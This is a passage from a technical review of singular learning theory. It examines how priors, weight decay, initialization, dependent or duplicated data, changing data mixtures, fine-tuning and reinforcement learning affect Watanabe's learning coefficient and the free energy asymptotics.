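Jeffreys' prior doesn't exist for most modern networks. Because ReLU units can be rescaled, the Fisher matrix has a zero eigenvalue at every parameter. Its determinant is therefore zero everywhere, so the prior density is also zero everywhere and can't be normalized. The same argument applies to the query and key matrices in attention and to polynomial networks. Removing the redundancy first, for example by replacing the weights a and b with the slope c = ab, gives a prior over functions rather than weights.

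### A hyperparameter that changes λ

Mixture models are the standard case in which tuning a prior changes the learning coefficient. A two-component mixture has the form r·p₁ + (1 − r)·p₂, and statisticians often give r a Dirichlet prior, with density proportional to r^(α−1)(1 − r)^(α−1). This density is infinite at r = 0 and r = 1 when α < 1, and zero there when α > 1.

Watanabe and Watanabe (2022), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Generalization Error in Multinomial Mixtures*, studied components that are multinomial distributions over J possible outcomes, with a single multinomial as the truth. They proved that

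λ = (J − 1)/2 + min(α/2, (J − 1)/4)

The first term comes from estimating the true outcome probabilities. The minimum arises because two components can represent one in two ways. One component's weight can go to zero. K is quadratic in r and the prior's exponent is α − 1, so this contributes α/2 by the |w|^a rule. Alternatively, both components can match the truth. K is then quartic in each of the J − 1 differences between them, which contributes (J − 1)/4.

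With 11 outcomes, λ rises from 5.05 at α = 0.1 to 7.5 at α = 5 and does not rise further. When α is below 5, the posterior gives one component a weight near zero. When α is above 5, it keeps both components and gives them nearly the same parameters. A researcher counting the components that remain could therefore find one or two in the same data, depending on α. *Asymptotic Accuracy of Bayes Estimation for Latent Variables with Redundancy* (2012) describes the same switch for binomial components at α = 1/2.

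Changing the width of a Gaussian prior can't cause such a switch in λ, because the density stays positive everywhere. This holds only if the width stays fixed as n grows, a condition that weight decay can violate.

### Weight decay as a prior

Weight decay in its simplest form adds κ|w|²/2 to the average loss, while a Gaussian prior with standard deviation s adds |w|²/(2ns²). The two agree when

s² = 1/(nκ)

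Weight decay therefore corresponds to a fixed Gaussian prior only if κ shrinks like 1/n. *Direct Message Approximation (DMA)* (2026), which trains networks by approximate Bayesian inference, omits the factor n and gives the variance as 1/κ for a loss averaged over the examples. With κ = 0.1 and a million examples, that would make s about 3.2 instead of the correct 0.0032.

Common advice on κ makes no reference to n. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.1 as typical for language models, and *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) says that implementations often use 0.01. If κ stays fixed, the matching prior gets narrower as data accumulate, and Watanabe's formula no longer applies. For one weight with K = (w − w0)²/2, and ignoring sampling noise, the penalty becomes

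½ log(1 + 1/κ) + nκw0²/(2(1 + κ))

The log n term has disappeared and a term proportional to n has replaced it.

Fixed decay can also remove singularities. In the model y = abx + noise with a true slope c greater than κ, the optimal parameters without decay form the hyperbola ab = c. With decay, there are only two optimal points, a = b = ±√(c − κ), and the penalized loss is quadratic around each.

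Weight decay in AdamW, the standard optimizer for large models, is even less like a prior. AdamW divides each weight's average gradient by g, the root mean square of that weight's recent gradients, but it does not divide the decay term by g. When the gradient step and the decay balance, the decay acts like a penalty of strength κg, which differs from weight to weight. Since g depends on the data and the batch size, no prior fixed in advance can reproduce this penalty.

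Plain Adam applied to the penalized loss is closer than AdamW to finding the peak of a posterior with a Gaussian prior, although *Direct Message Approximation (DMA)* calls AdamW the closest gradient-based counterpart. Plain Adam regularizes weights with large gradients less strongly during training, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* points out, but it can converge only where the gradient of the penalized loss is zero, as it is at the posterior's peak.

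Weight size under AdamW depends on the learning rate. This is further evidence that AdamW's decay is not a prior, because a posterior doesn't depend on the learning rate. *Weibull Weight-Scale Parameter Evolution under AdamW Training Dynamics* (2026) tracks the typical weight size in Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters. The size follows a moving target proportional to the square root of the learning rate, so halving the learning rate lowers the target by 29%.

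Even if weight decay matched a prior exactly, training would give only the posterior's peak, which is a single point, while λ measures the volume of good parameters. Weight decay can still affect the measured λ by changing where training ends. Lau and colleagues found that stronger L2 regularization went with lower LLC estimates in an image classifier. The width of a fixed Gaussian prior doesn't change the LLC at a given point, so the estimates probably differed because training reached different points.

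### Initialization

The optimizer starts at a point drawn from the initialization distribution. That distribution affects the trained weights only through the path training takes from there, whereas a prior reweights every parameter setting, wherever training began.

The model y = abx + noise shows that a prior and an initialization can give different results even when they use the same distribution. Suppose the true slope is 1, and a and b are initialized from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. Gradient flow on the average loss keeps a² − b² constant, so its standard deviation is 0.02 both before and after training. If the same Gaussian is used as a prior, the posterior also concentrates on the hyperbola ab = 1 with enough data, but the standard deviation of a² − b² is 0.2. The prior limits how far the posterior spreads along the hyperbola, but gradient flow stays closer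 to the balanced solutions where |a| = |b|.

Researchers can use an initialization distribution as their prior, and the theorems then apply to the Bayesian learner with that prior. *Direct Message Approximation (DMA)* does something similar. It sets the prior variance of each weight to about one over the number of inputs to its layer, a scaling taken from initialization. This prior is narrow in a wide layer. With 10,000 inputs, its standard deviation is 0.01, so a trained weight of 0.05 lies five standard deviations from zero.

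### When the constant exceeds the logarithm

A narrow prior has a cost that the free energy formula puts in its bounded remainder. Take K = (w − w0)²/2 again, now with a fixed Gaussian prior of standard deviation s. Ignoring sampling noise, the penalty is

½ log(1 + ns²) + w0²/(2(s² + 1/n))

For large n this approaches ½ log n + log s + w0²/(2s²). The last term doesn't grow with n, but it is larger than ½ log n until n reaches exp(w0²/s²).

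| w0/s | Prior cost w0²/(2s²) | n at which ½ log n is as large |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 8,100 |
| 4 | 8 | 8.9 million |
| 5 | 12.5 | 72 billion |
| 10 | 50 | 3 × 10⁴³ |

If the best weight is more than about five standard deviations from zero, the "constant" term is larger than the logarithmic term for nearly any real dataset.

Prediction error reaches its asymptotic form at a much smaller n, because it depends on how fast the penalty grows and not on its size. With w0 = 1 and s = 0.1, the slope of the penalty against log n is 12.8 at n = 100, 0.99 at n = 10,000 and 0.505 at n = 1,000,000. The slope settles at λ = 1/2 once n is well above w0²/s⁴, which is 10,000 here. So λ/n can describe the error accurately while λ log n is still a small part of the free energy.

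The prior penalty matters more in determining which solution the posterior favours. Suppose two solutions fit equally well, but one has a λ lower by 2 and a prior penalty higher by 50. The posterior favours the one with lower λ only when n exceeds e²⁵, or about 72 billion. This example quantifies Skalse's complaint that the theory leaves out the prior's influence at realistic sample sizes.

Watanabe's 2024 review suggests a partial remedy, which is to treat the prior as part of the model instead of a belief, because individual weights in a singular model have no fixed meaning and nobody can have prior knowledge about them. Researchers can then tune the prior's width by cross-validation or by minimizing the free energy. In the one-weight example, minimizing the penalty puts s close to w0 and cuts the prior term from 50 to 0.5. But a network's many weights usually share a few widths, so tuning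 can't fit a separate width to each weight.

### Restricting the prior to a neighbourhood

Lau and colleagues avoid choosing a global prior by restricting the prior to the small ball around a local minimum w* that defines the LLC, and rescaling it so that the ball has probability 1. This meets several of Watanabe's conditions by construction. The parameter set is compact, so the weights are bounded, and it has an analytic boundary and a minimizer in its interior. The restriction also excludes distant solutions that fit equally well but give a different distribution. The loss must still be analytic, the data i.i.d. and the variance relatively finite. Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable the variance condition is for real data.

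The rescaling also removes the free energy term that comes from the neighbourhood's prior probability. With w0 = 1 and s = 0.1, the original prior gives the interval from 0.95 to 1.05 a probability of about 10⁻²¹, which adds 48 to the free energy. The restricted prior gives it probability 1, so it adds nothing. Removing the term doesn't change λ, but a researcher has to add such terms back to find out which of two neighbourhoods the full posterior favours.

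For computation, Lau and colleagues replace the ball with a Gaussian centred on w*, proportional to exp(−γ|w − w*|²/2). They conjecture that the resulting coefficient equals the LLC under suitable conditions on γ, which they leave to future work. Fixing γ does not guarantee this in general, because a Gaussian is positive everywhere. For example, take K = a²b⁴ and w* = (0, 1), where the LLC is 1/2. The axis b = 0 is one unit away and has an LLC of 1/4. The Gaussian's log density is γ/2 lower at the nearest point on the axis than at w*, but the smaller LLC raises the log posterior mass there by ¼ log n. For any fixed γ, the posterior therefore concentrates near the axis once n is large enough.

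Letting γ grow faster than log n prevents this move. But if a distant region's loss is lower by Δ, moving there gains nΔ, so γ must grow in proportion to n to keep the posterior near w*. The pull towards w* then constrains every direction about as strongly as the data do, which hides the degeneracy that the LLC is meant to measure. At a local minimum that is not global, the Gaussian version can therefore replace the ball only over a limited range of n.

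Hitchcock and colleagues use the Gaussian version at successive points of a training run. Each local model has its own prior, centred on the weights that training on the data had produced by that point. A series of these models therefore does not describe a single Bayesian learner over time, and none of them explains why training reached the weights at its centre.

In grokking, a network memorizes its training data and starts to generalize only after much more training. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz et al., 2026) derives LLC formulas for small networks that learn addition modulo a prime, and uses them to rank the memorizing and generalizing solutions. It explicitly treats the timing of the switch between them as a separate question, to be explained by the optimizer's dynamics. The dataset doesn't change during training, so the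 Bayesian posterior is the same before and after the switch and can't explain the delay.

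## Dependent and repeated training data

Watanabe's theorems assume that the n training items are independent draws from one distribution. Text breaks this assumption. The tokens of a document share a topic and an author, documents quote and revise one another, some documents appear in a corpus many times, and training may pass over the whole corpus more than once. The λ log n term in the free energy remains under many kinds of dependence, but the error on a new, independent item often no longer follows λ/n.

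### What counts as one item

Tokens within a document are dependent, but documents may be roughly independent of each other. If so, the theorems can apply with n as the number of documents. The product of a language model's next-token probabilities is the probability it assigns to the whole document, which serves as the likelihood used in the theorems.

Suppose a corpus contains a million independent documents of 1,000 tokens each. K for a document is 1,000 times the average K per token, but this constant factor doesn't affect λ. Counting tokens instead of documents only moves λ log 1,000, or about 6.9λ, from the bounded remainder into the main term. If documents come in related groups, such as versions of the same news report, each group can count as one item.

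The choice of unit also determines which error λ/n describes. If the items are documents, that error is the excess loss on a whole new document for a learner that keeps updating its posterior as it processes the document. A network with frozen weights does not make these updates.

For hidden Markov models, whether the theory applies depends on what counts as one sample. In these models, a hidden state changes at random from step to step, and each state produces an observation. Yamazaki and Watanabe (2003), in *Stochastic complexities of hidden Markov models*, used algebraic geometry to find how fast the free energy grows. Yamazaki (2009), in *On the likelihood function of HMMs for a long data sequence*, explains that algebraic geometry gives the generalization error when the data are many separate sequences, but that no theory yet covered a single very long sequence. In his experiments with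 a single long sequence, the likelihood contained a factor with a local maximum, which can slow learning.

*An asymptotic approximation of the marginal likelihood for general Markov models* (2010) doesn't fill this gap, although the word "Markov" in its title may suggest a time series. Its models place binary variables on a tree in which only the leaves are observed, and each data item is a joint observation of all the leaves rather than a step in time.

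Matsumoto and Watanabe (2009), in *Structure estimation using time-dependent data in hidden Markov models*, found by simulation that the error fell like 1/n, with a coefficient that depended strongly on the time-dependence of the true process. This doesn't prove that dependence changes the law, because λ varies with the true process. For instance, a model with two hidden states has redundant parameters if the true observations are independent, so its λ would change with the time-dependence even if the data were separate sequences.

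### Cumulative loss and fresh-item loss

By the chain rule, F_n is the total log loss of a learner who predicts each item from the ones before it. The Jensen upper bound that Nagayasu and Watanabe used needs no independence, because it depends on the data only through the expected gap summed over all items. If the average gap K obeys the volume law, then

expected total excess loss ≤ λ log n − (m−1) log log n + C

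where the excess is relative to w0. With λ = 5 and a million items, λ log n is 69, so the average excess per item is at most 0.00007 plus C/n. *On Learnability under General Stochastic Processes* (2020) also measures performance cumulatively, following the theory of online learning.

A bound on the total doesn't control the error on a fresh item. Suppose the observations are Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and the correlation between two of them is ρ raised to the power of their distance in time. The learner wrongly treats them as independent draws from a Gaussian with unknown mean w and variance 1, and has a very wide prior. Then K = w²/2 and λ = 1/2. The posterior centres on the sample mean, whose variance is about τ/n, with

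τ = (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)

The expected excess loss on a fresh, independent item is τ/(2n). With ρ = 0.9, τ is 19 and the excess loss is 9.5/n, or 19 times λ/n. But the expected excess loss on the next item in the sequence is still 0.5/n, whatever ρ is. The next item tends to lie on the same side of zero as the recent ones, and so does the sample mean. To leading order, this cancels the extra loss.

In the extreme case, all n items are copies of a single draw. Each item still has the right distribution, so the cumulative bound holds. But the posterior concentrates on that one value, and the expected error on a fresh item stays near 1/2 however large n is.

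### Replacing the limit law for the noise

The half of Watanabe's proof that deals with fluctuations divides f by u^k. This step depends only on the distribution of a single item, so it still works when the items are dependent. To cover dependent data, the proof still needs a limit law for sums of dependent terms that holds over the whole resolved parameter set at once. Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara (2026), in *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models*, call the extension beyond i.i.d. data an open research direction.

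Part of the extension looks routine. A stationary sequence is mixing if items far apart in time are nearly independent, and geometrically mixing if their dependence falls exponentially with distance. *On Learnability under General Stochastic Processes* remarks that learning theory for mixing data closely resembles the i.i.d. theory. For singular models, the following sketch, which is not a published theorem, gives the free energy formula when the learner treats geometrically mixing items as independent and Watanabe's other conditions hold.

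1. The covariances between items add up to a finite number, so the variance of ξ_n(u) stays bounded as n grows.
2. The same is true of the derivatives of ξ_n in u, because a(x,u) is analytic in u and has enough finite moments.
3. By Sobolev's inequality, bounds on the mean squares of enough derivatives bound the function itself, so the largest value of ξ_n over the compact resolved set stays bounded in probability.
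4. A bounded ξ_n changes the integral for the marginal likelihood only by a bounded factor, which leaves λ log n − (m−1) log log n + O_p(1).

The λ/n law doesn't follow, as the Gaussian example showed. In that example, the noise-fitting term A in Watanabe's expression (λ + A/2 − B/2)/n has expectation τ, while the posterior spread B is still 1, so the error is τ/(2n).

Slowly decaying dependence is worse because it can make the noise unbounded. If correlations in the Gaussian example decayed only as the inverse square root of distance, the variance of the sum would grow like n^(3/2), and the free energy would gain a negative term of order √n. Whether text mixes fast enough is an empirical question, and the answer matters more for a corpus read as one stream than for separate documents.

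Dependence causes fewer problems when the model represents it correctly. Suppose a language model has a limited context and some parameter w0 gives the true next-token probabilities. For each token, f is the sum of its expected value given the context and a remainder. The remainders form a martingale difference sequence, meaning each has mean zero given everything before it, so they are uncorrelated even though the tokens are correlated. If there are finitely many contexts, the expected values are at most a constant times K, so after division by √K their contribution vanishes on the optimal set. The noise on that set has the same covariance as with independent pairs of context and token, so the error should again be λ/n when contexts come from the stationary distribution.

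A simple test is an autoregression in which each observation is w times the previous one plus standard Gaussian noise. The posterior mean of w has variance of about (1 − w²)/n, and the typical squared observation is 1/(1 − w²). These factors cancel, so the prediction error is about 1/(2n) at both w = 0 and w = 0.9. Writing w = ab makes the model singular but doesn't change the error to leading order, because λ is still 1/2.

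*How Patterns Dictate Learnability in Sequential Data* (2025) gives a theorem on the excess loss of regular models trained on dependent data. The theorem assumes geometric mixing, a unique optimum and a positive definite Hessian. With p parameters and k observations, the excess loss is p/(2k) − p/(4k²) plus smaller terms, so the speed of mixing doesn't appear in the leading term. The assumptions on the optimum exclude singular models.

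Hidden Markov models with surplus states are harder, because their predictions depend on the entire past. If the hidden state almost never changes, distant observations still affect the predictions, so no short context is enough. Gassiat and Rousseau (2012), in *About the posterior distribution in hidden Markov models*, point out that the likelihood ratio is unbounded when the model has too many states. They choose priors that penalize the troublesome parameters and prove a rate at which the posterior concentrates on the true density of a fixed number of consecutive observations. *Overfitting hidden Markov models with an unknown number of states* (2016) studies how the prior's hyperparameters affect the posterior in the same setting. These results concern concentration rates and don't supply the limit law that λ/n would require.

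### Exchangeable data and shuffled corpora

Data are exchangeable if reordering them doesn't change their joint probability. By de Finetti's theorem, an infinite exchangeable sequence can be treated as i.i.d. data from an unknown, random distribution q. Watanabe points out in his 2024 review that anyone who pairs a model with a prior already treats the data as exchangeable, and so has to allow for such a q.

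The theorems then apply with the λ of the q that was drawn. In the model y = abx + noise, if the true slope comes from a continuous distribution, it is nonzero with probability 1, so m = 1. *Predictive PAC Learning and Process Decompositions* (2013) proves generalization bounds for mixtures of learnable processes, including exchangeable sequences, by redefining the goal of learning. One sequence gives a learner information only about the process in the mixture that produced it.

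Shuffling a corpus makes its order exchangeable but doesn't make its items independent. De Finetti's theorem requires a sequence that could continue forever, but a corpus is finite. If a shuffled corpus has a million items and every item occurs exactly twice, a sample of 1,000 items contains half a matching pair on average and looks independent. The full corpus contains 500,000 pairs, and the first copy of any item guarantees that a second will appear later.

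### Duplicates and repeated passes

If every item appears c times and the learner treats the copies as new data, each likelihood p(X_i|w) enters the posterior c times. The result is the posterior at inverse temperature β = c, which raises the likelihood to the power c. Watanabe (2010), in *Asymptotic Equivalence of Bayes Cross Validation and Widely Applicable Information Criterion*, gives the error at any fixed β. With β = c and n distinct items, it becomes

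error ≈ [(λ − ν)/c + ν]/n

Here ν is the singular fluctuation, which equals c/2 times the expected sum, over the distinct items, of the posterior variance of log p(X_i|w). Unlike λ, ν generally depends on c.

Watanabe (2009) notes in *Equations of States in Statistical Learning for a Nonparametrizable and Regular Case* that λ = ν = d/2 for a regular model that contains the truth. The error is then d/(2n) for every c, so copies don't change it to leading order. Counting them as new data would wrongly predict d/(2cn).

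If a regular model doesn't contain the true distribution, ν is half the trace of IJ⁻¹, where I is the covariance of the gradient of log p(x|w) at the optimum and J is the Hessian of the loss. For example, if a learner estimates a mean and assumes noise of variance 1 when the true variance is 4, then λ = 1/2 and ν = 2, and two copies of the data raise the error from 0.5/n to 1.25/n. If the true variance is 1/4, then ν = 1/8 and two copies lower the error to 0.31/n, because the assumed variance is too large and duplication partly corrects it.

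Repeated data can remove the advantage that singularity gives a model. One example is regression on three uncorrelated inputs of variance 1, with output a(u·x), where u is a weight vector of length 1 and the true function is zero. The prior is uniform on a between −1 and 1 and on the direction of u. Since K = a²/2, λ is 1/2. The table compares this model with ordinary linear regression, which has three free weights, on the same inputs. The values for the singular model come from numerical integration over the limiting posterior.

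| Copies of each item | n × error, singular model | n × error, ordinary regression |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 1.06 | 1.50 |
| 10 | 1.31 | 1.50 |
| Limit of many | 1.50 | 1.50 |

With one copy of the data, the posterior spreads over many directions u, and their average prediction is close to zero. Extra copies concentrate the posterior on the direction that best fits the noise. As the number of copies grows without bound, the posterior converges to the maximum likelihood estimate, which does not benefit from the singularity.

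For most networks, nobody knows ν exactly, but it can be estimated by sampling. *Singular Fluctuation as Specific Heat in Bayesian Learning* (2025) reports estimates at seven inverse temperatures β from 0.25 to 2, where β = 2 corresponds to two copies of the data. Its estimator has a factor of β²/2 where Watanabe's has β/2, so the value at β = 2 must be halved before use in the error formula.

Real duplication is uneven, which can substantially increase the error even in a regular model. Suppose 10% of the distinct items appear ten times and the rest once, and an item's content is unrelated to its number of copies. Noise from the repeated items then dominates, and the error grows by a factor equal to the mean of the squared number of copies divided by the square of the mean number, which is 10.9/1.9², or about 3. A million distinct items then give the same error as about 330,000 items without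 duplicates, and removing the duplicates would eliminate this increase. If frequently repeated items differ in content from the rest, duplication also changes the distribution that the model learns.

Repeated passes in ordinary training give the optimizer more steps on the same loss function rather than raising β. Copying every item c times leaves the average loss unchanged, so gradient descent on that average follows the same path as it would without the copies. The formula with β = c describes a Bayesian learner who counts each pass as new evidence.

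### Cross-validation and WAIC

Statisticians estimate the generalization loss from training data in two common ways. Leave-one-out cross-validation predicts each item from all the others and averages the log losses. The widely applicable information criterion (WAIC) starts from the training loss of the predictive distribution and adds the posterior variance of log p(X_i|w), averaged over the items. Watanabe proved that for i.i.d. data the two estimates differ by O_p(1/n²), even in singular models.

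WAIC and leave-one-out cross-validation can differ in regression when the inputs are fixed or dependent and the outputs are independent given the inputs. Watanabe writes in his 2022 review that WAIC then estimates the loss on new outputs at the same inputs, but leave-one-out cross-validation does not. The reason is that leaving out an item also removes its input.

For example, let y = wx + noise, with nine inputs at 1, one input at 9, noise of variance 1 and a very wide prior. The expected excess loss on new outputs at these ten inputs averages 0.037. The WAIC estimate of it averages 0.039, and the leave-one-out estimate averages 0.120. When leave-one-out removes the item at 9, the other nine items contain only a tenth of the information about the slope, so the prediction for the removed output is poor.

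*When LOO and other cross-validation approaches are valid* (2018) is more favourable to leave-one-out for fixed inputs, because the method is stable, easy to compute and still informative about repeated experiments. This view is reasonable when no single input has much influence. For example, with ten equal inputs, the true value is 0.048, WAIC gives 0.052 and leave-one-out gives 0.053.

If the outputs are dependent too, the criteria can agree and both be wrong. For correlated Gaussian observations with ρ = 0.9, the error on a fresh item is 9.5/n, but both criteria estimate it as −8.5/n on average, relative to the training loss of w0. Watanabe proved for independent data that the generalization error and the cross-validation error of one sample add to 2λ/n, to leading order. The sum is still 2λ/n = 1/n here, so dependence that raises the generalization error must lower the cross-validation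 error. He uses independence at a different step, where he equates the expected leave-one-out loss with the expected generalization loss after n − 1 items.

Duplicates bias leave-one-out cross-validation in a similar way, because a copy of the omitted item stays in the training data. For a regular one-parameter model trained on two copies of each item, the estimated excess loss is zero to leading order, but the true value is 0.5/n. Leaving out all copies of an item together solves this.

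*Covariance-Corrected WAIC for Bayesian Sequential Data Models* (2025) proposes correcting WAIC for the covariance between observations in a sequence. Other methods leave out a block of neighbouring items, or predict each item only from earlier ones (leave-future-out). If leave-future-out starts from the first item, its total loss is exactly the free energy. *Cross-validatory model selection for Bayesian autoregressions with exogenous regressors* (2023) notes that large-sample theory supports both ordinary and specialized cross-validation schemes for models of serially dependent data, but does not account for how much the estimates vary in finite samples.

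## Changing data distributions and training order

Training data can be independent and still violate Watanabe's first condition, because the items may come from different distributions. A curriculum presents easy examples before hard ones, engineers change the mix of sources late in pretraining, fine-tuning switches to a new dataset, and a reinforcement learning agent generates its own data. Reordering a fixed set of examples does not change the final posterior, but changing the proportions can matter a great deal. Even a source whose share of the data shrinks to zero can change the coefficient of log n.

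### Reordering a fixed dataset

The posterior is proportional to φ(w) p(X1|w) ⋯ p(Xn|w), and the order of the factors doesn't change the product. So two Bayesian learners that see the same examples in different orders end with the same posterior, predictions and free energy. Partway through, their posteriors differ only because they have seen different examples. A curriculum that changes the finished network must therefore do so through the optimizer.

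The result of stochastic gradient descent can depend on the order of the examples even in a regular model with one weight. Suppose the loss is (y − w)²/2, with 100 examples at y = 1 and 100 at y = −1. Under a wide prior centred at zero, the posterior is centred at zero whatever the order. With a learning rate of 0.1, gradient descent ends at w = −0.9999 if all the 1s come first, and typically within about 0.2 of zero if the data are shuffled. With a learning rate of 1/i at step i, w is the running mean of the examples, so the final value doesn't depend on their order.

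Controlled studies of language models find that training order changes the trained network, though often only slightly. In *Data Efficacy for Language Model Training* (2025), conventional training averaged 36.37 across eight benchmarks. Sorting the examples by a data score gave 36.45 in ascending order and 35.08 in descending order, and a "folding" order gave 37.39. The ascending gain of 0.08 points is negligible, and two benchmarks, LAMBADA and SciQ, account for the entire drop under descending order.

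A curriculum stopped early also leaves out the hardest examples, so its benefit may come from selection instead of order. *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) tested this by taking the data that three curricula had used up to their best checkpoints, shuffling it and retraining. Models trained on the shuffled subsets beat those trained on the full data in random order, and models trained on the subsets in curriculum order did better still. The comparison somewhat favours the ordered runs, because the researchers chose curricula that had peaked early and cut each one at its peak.

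*Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) trained Pythia models, a family of open language models, on a fixed set of sequences in random order and under three linguistic curricula. All the runs went through the same sequence of phases, but the data order changed how long they spent in each. Random order gave noisier gradients than the curricula in the smaller models, and this difference shrank as the models grew. Sorting by linguistic difficulty also changes when a model sees each data source, so the experiment can't separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of source timing.

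### Changing the proportions

When examples come from several sources, each source has its own gap function, and the sum of these gaps over the examples replaces nK(w) in the free energy. Consider a model with two parameters, w1 and w2, whose true values are both zero. An example from source A measures w1² + w2², and an example from source B measures w1 and w2 separately. With Gaussian noise and suitable scaling,

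K_A = (w1² + w2²)² and K_B = w1² + w2²

The region where K_A ≤ ε is a disc of radius ε^(1/4). Its area is proportional to √ε, so λ = 1/2. K_B is the regular case, with λ = 1.

Now suppose that the learner sees n examples of A and n^γ examples of B, with γ between 0 and 1. The data rule out parameters where nK_A + n^γK_B is well above 1. What remains is a disc on which w1² + w2² is below both n^(−1/2) and n^(−γ), up to constants. Since the area is proportional to the smaller of these, the free energy penalty grows like

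max(1/2, γ) log n

The table uses a uniform prior on the unit disc and leaves out sampling noise.

| γ | Examples of B | Share of B | Coefficient of log n | Penalty at n = 10⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.0001% | 1/2 | 7.0 |
| 1/2 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 1/2 | 7.5 |
| 3/4 | 31,623 | 3.1% | 3/4 | 10.4 |
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 50% | 1 | 13.8 |

For every γ below 1, the share of B tends to zero, so the limiting mixture is pure A, which has λ = 1/2. But the coefficient of log n in the penalty is γ whenever γ is above 1/2. If B arrives at an irregular rate, the penalty may not follow any single multiple of log n.

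The total penalty is still the same in every order, but the order determines how the excess loss is split between A and B. With γ = 3/4, a learner that sees A first has a total excess loss of 7.0 on A and 3.3 on B. If it sees B first, the excess is 10.4 on B and only 0.002 on the million examples of A that follow.

### When a limiting mixture is enough

The standard theorem applies again if all sources have an optimal parameter in common and each source's fraction of the data tends to a positive limit. The ratio of the average gap to the limiting mixture's gap then tends to 1 throughout the relevant region. For the noise, Lyapunov's central limit theorem replaces the usual one. It allows terms with different distributions, as long as their variances don't shrink to zero and their moments of order slightly above two stay bounded. Watanabe's other conditions must still hold for the sources.

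A data source whose share shrinks to zero is harmless if its gap is at most a constant times the gap of the limiting mixture. In the example, a few samples from A among many from B make no difference, because K_A is smaller than K_B near the optimum. The condition fails for a few samples from B among many from A, because K_B is much larger than K_A there.

The theorem can therefore hold at the end of a pretraining run that switches mixtures after 90% of its data, with λ computed from the pooled data. By the comparison rule in Watanabe's review, λ is the same for any mixture that gives every source a positive share, and it is at least as large as the λ of each source alone. But the effect of a small share can take a lot of data to appear. With one example of B for every thousand of A, λ is exactly 1, but the slope of the penalty against log n is 0.53 at ten thousand examples of A, 0.71 at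 a million and 0.98 at a hundred million.

The λ/n law may not hold if the sources have different best parameters. Suppose a learner estimates a single mean, using an assumed variance of 1 and a very wide prior. The data come from two equally common sources with means 1 and −1, each with variance 1. If every item is drawn at random from the mixture, the excess loss on a fresh draw is 0.5/n, as the law predicts. If exactly half the items come from each source, the sample mean varies less and the 1/n term of the excess loss is zero.

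Some methods also adjust the data mixture during training. *Small Models Scout Bottleneck Order for Large-Model Data Control* (2026) describes several that use the model's current losses on different skills to set the next proportions. Each mixture depends on earlier data, so the items are no longer independent. Each item is still a fresh draw once the mixture is set, so a martingale argument might control the noise. The same paper cites evidence that data mixing can cause phase transitions that depend on the mixing ratio and the model's size.

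### Fine-tuning and shifted test data

A fine-tuned network is usually not close to the posterior for all the data it has seen. Suppose a million pretraining examples favour w = 0, a thousand fine-tuning examples favour w = 1, and both losses are quadratic with the same curvature. The joint posterior centres on about w = 0.001. Gradient descent on the fine-tuning data alone moves towards w = 1, because the pretraining examples no longer contribute to the loss.

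Treating fine-tuning as a new learning problem is more realistic, with a prior centred on the pretrained weights and n equal to the number of fine-tuning examples. The theorems can then apply, though an optimizer is still not guaranteed to reach the posterior for that problem. One set of weights may also be optimal for both pretraining and fine-tuning, because a large language model's predictions can depend on the kind of text, which is often clear from the context.

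Even if a single parameter is optimal for both training and testing, λ/n describes the error only on the training distribution. Suppose each training example is a measurement of w³ with noise of variance 1, and the true value is w = 0. Then K = w⁶/2, λ = 1/6, and the error at a million examples is 0.00000017. If the test examples are measurements of w itself, numerical integration over the posterior gives an error of about 0.08 n^(−1/3), or 0.0008. This is nearly 5,000 times larger because training constrains w much less tightly than w³.

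Yamazaki, Kawanabe and colleagues, in *Asymptotic Bayesian Generalization Error when Training and Test Distributions are Different*, prove an upper bound on the error in such cases. They find that lower-order terms, which are negligible without a shift, become important because the error now depends on how much one test item, instead of one more training item, adds to the free energy. In the w³ example, the test item changes neither λ log n nor the constant term, so the error comes entirely from terms that vanish as n grows.

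A milder shift changes only the constant multiplying 1/n. If a realizable model predicts y from x, the distribution of y given x stays fixed, and no input is more than M times as common in testing as in training, then the test error is at most M times what it would be without the shift, because the prediction error at each input is nonnegative. This bound is Mλ/n to leading order.

Researchers can estimate the loss under a distribution shift by weighting the training examples. *Posterior Covariance Information Criterion* (2021) extends WAIC to cases where the likelihood used for fitting differs from the one used for evaluation. It replaces WAIC's posterior variance with a posterior covariance between the two likelihoods, and needs only one sampling run. The estimate is asymptotically unbiased for regular and singular models under mild conditions.

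### Replacing log loss with regret

In reinforcement learning, the policy chooses the actions, so changing its weights also changes the data it collects. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) extend the free energy formula to this setting in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*. They replace the log loss with the regret G(w), which is the best achievable expected return minus the expected return of the policy with weights w. The posterior is then proportional to exp(−nG_n(w)) φ(w), where G_n estimates the regret from n recorded episodes.

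Because earlier policies may have produced those episodes, the estimate multiplies each episode's regret by the ratio of its probability under w to its probability under the policy that generated it. The environment's transition probabilities cancel in this ratio. Each term then has expectation G(w) whichever policy collected the episode, so the same function G applies to all the data even though they come from many distributions.

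Elliott and colleagues prove that near a global minimum the free energy is λ log n − (m−1) log log n plus a bounded term, with λ and m computed from G. They also prove a version for other local minima, assuming a form of relatively finite variance. The theorem assumes analytic policies, compact W and a positive analytic prior. The policies that collect the data must also converge to a non-optimal limit, because an optimal policy gives harmful episodes probability zero, which would put zero in the denominator of the probability ratios.

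The theorem's main new condition is that no possible episode earns more than the best expected return from its starting state. This holds in a deterministic environment if the model contains an optimal policy. Under this condition, an episode's regret is never negative, so a policy with zero average regret has zero regret on every episode it can produce. The noise therefore vanishes on the optimal set, and the bounded term in the free energy converges to a constant instead of a random variable.

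Random rewards can violate the condition. If two slot machines have the same expected payoff, both choices are optimal, but their average payoffs over n episodes differ by order 1/√n. The free energy can then have a term of order √n, as in the ties that Nagayasu and Watanabe studied. Elliott and colleagues leave this case open.

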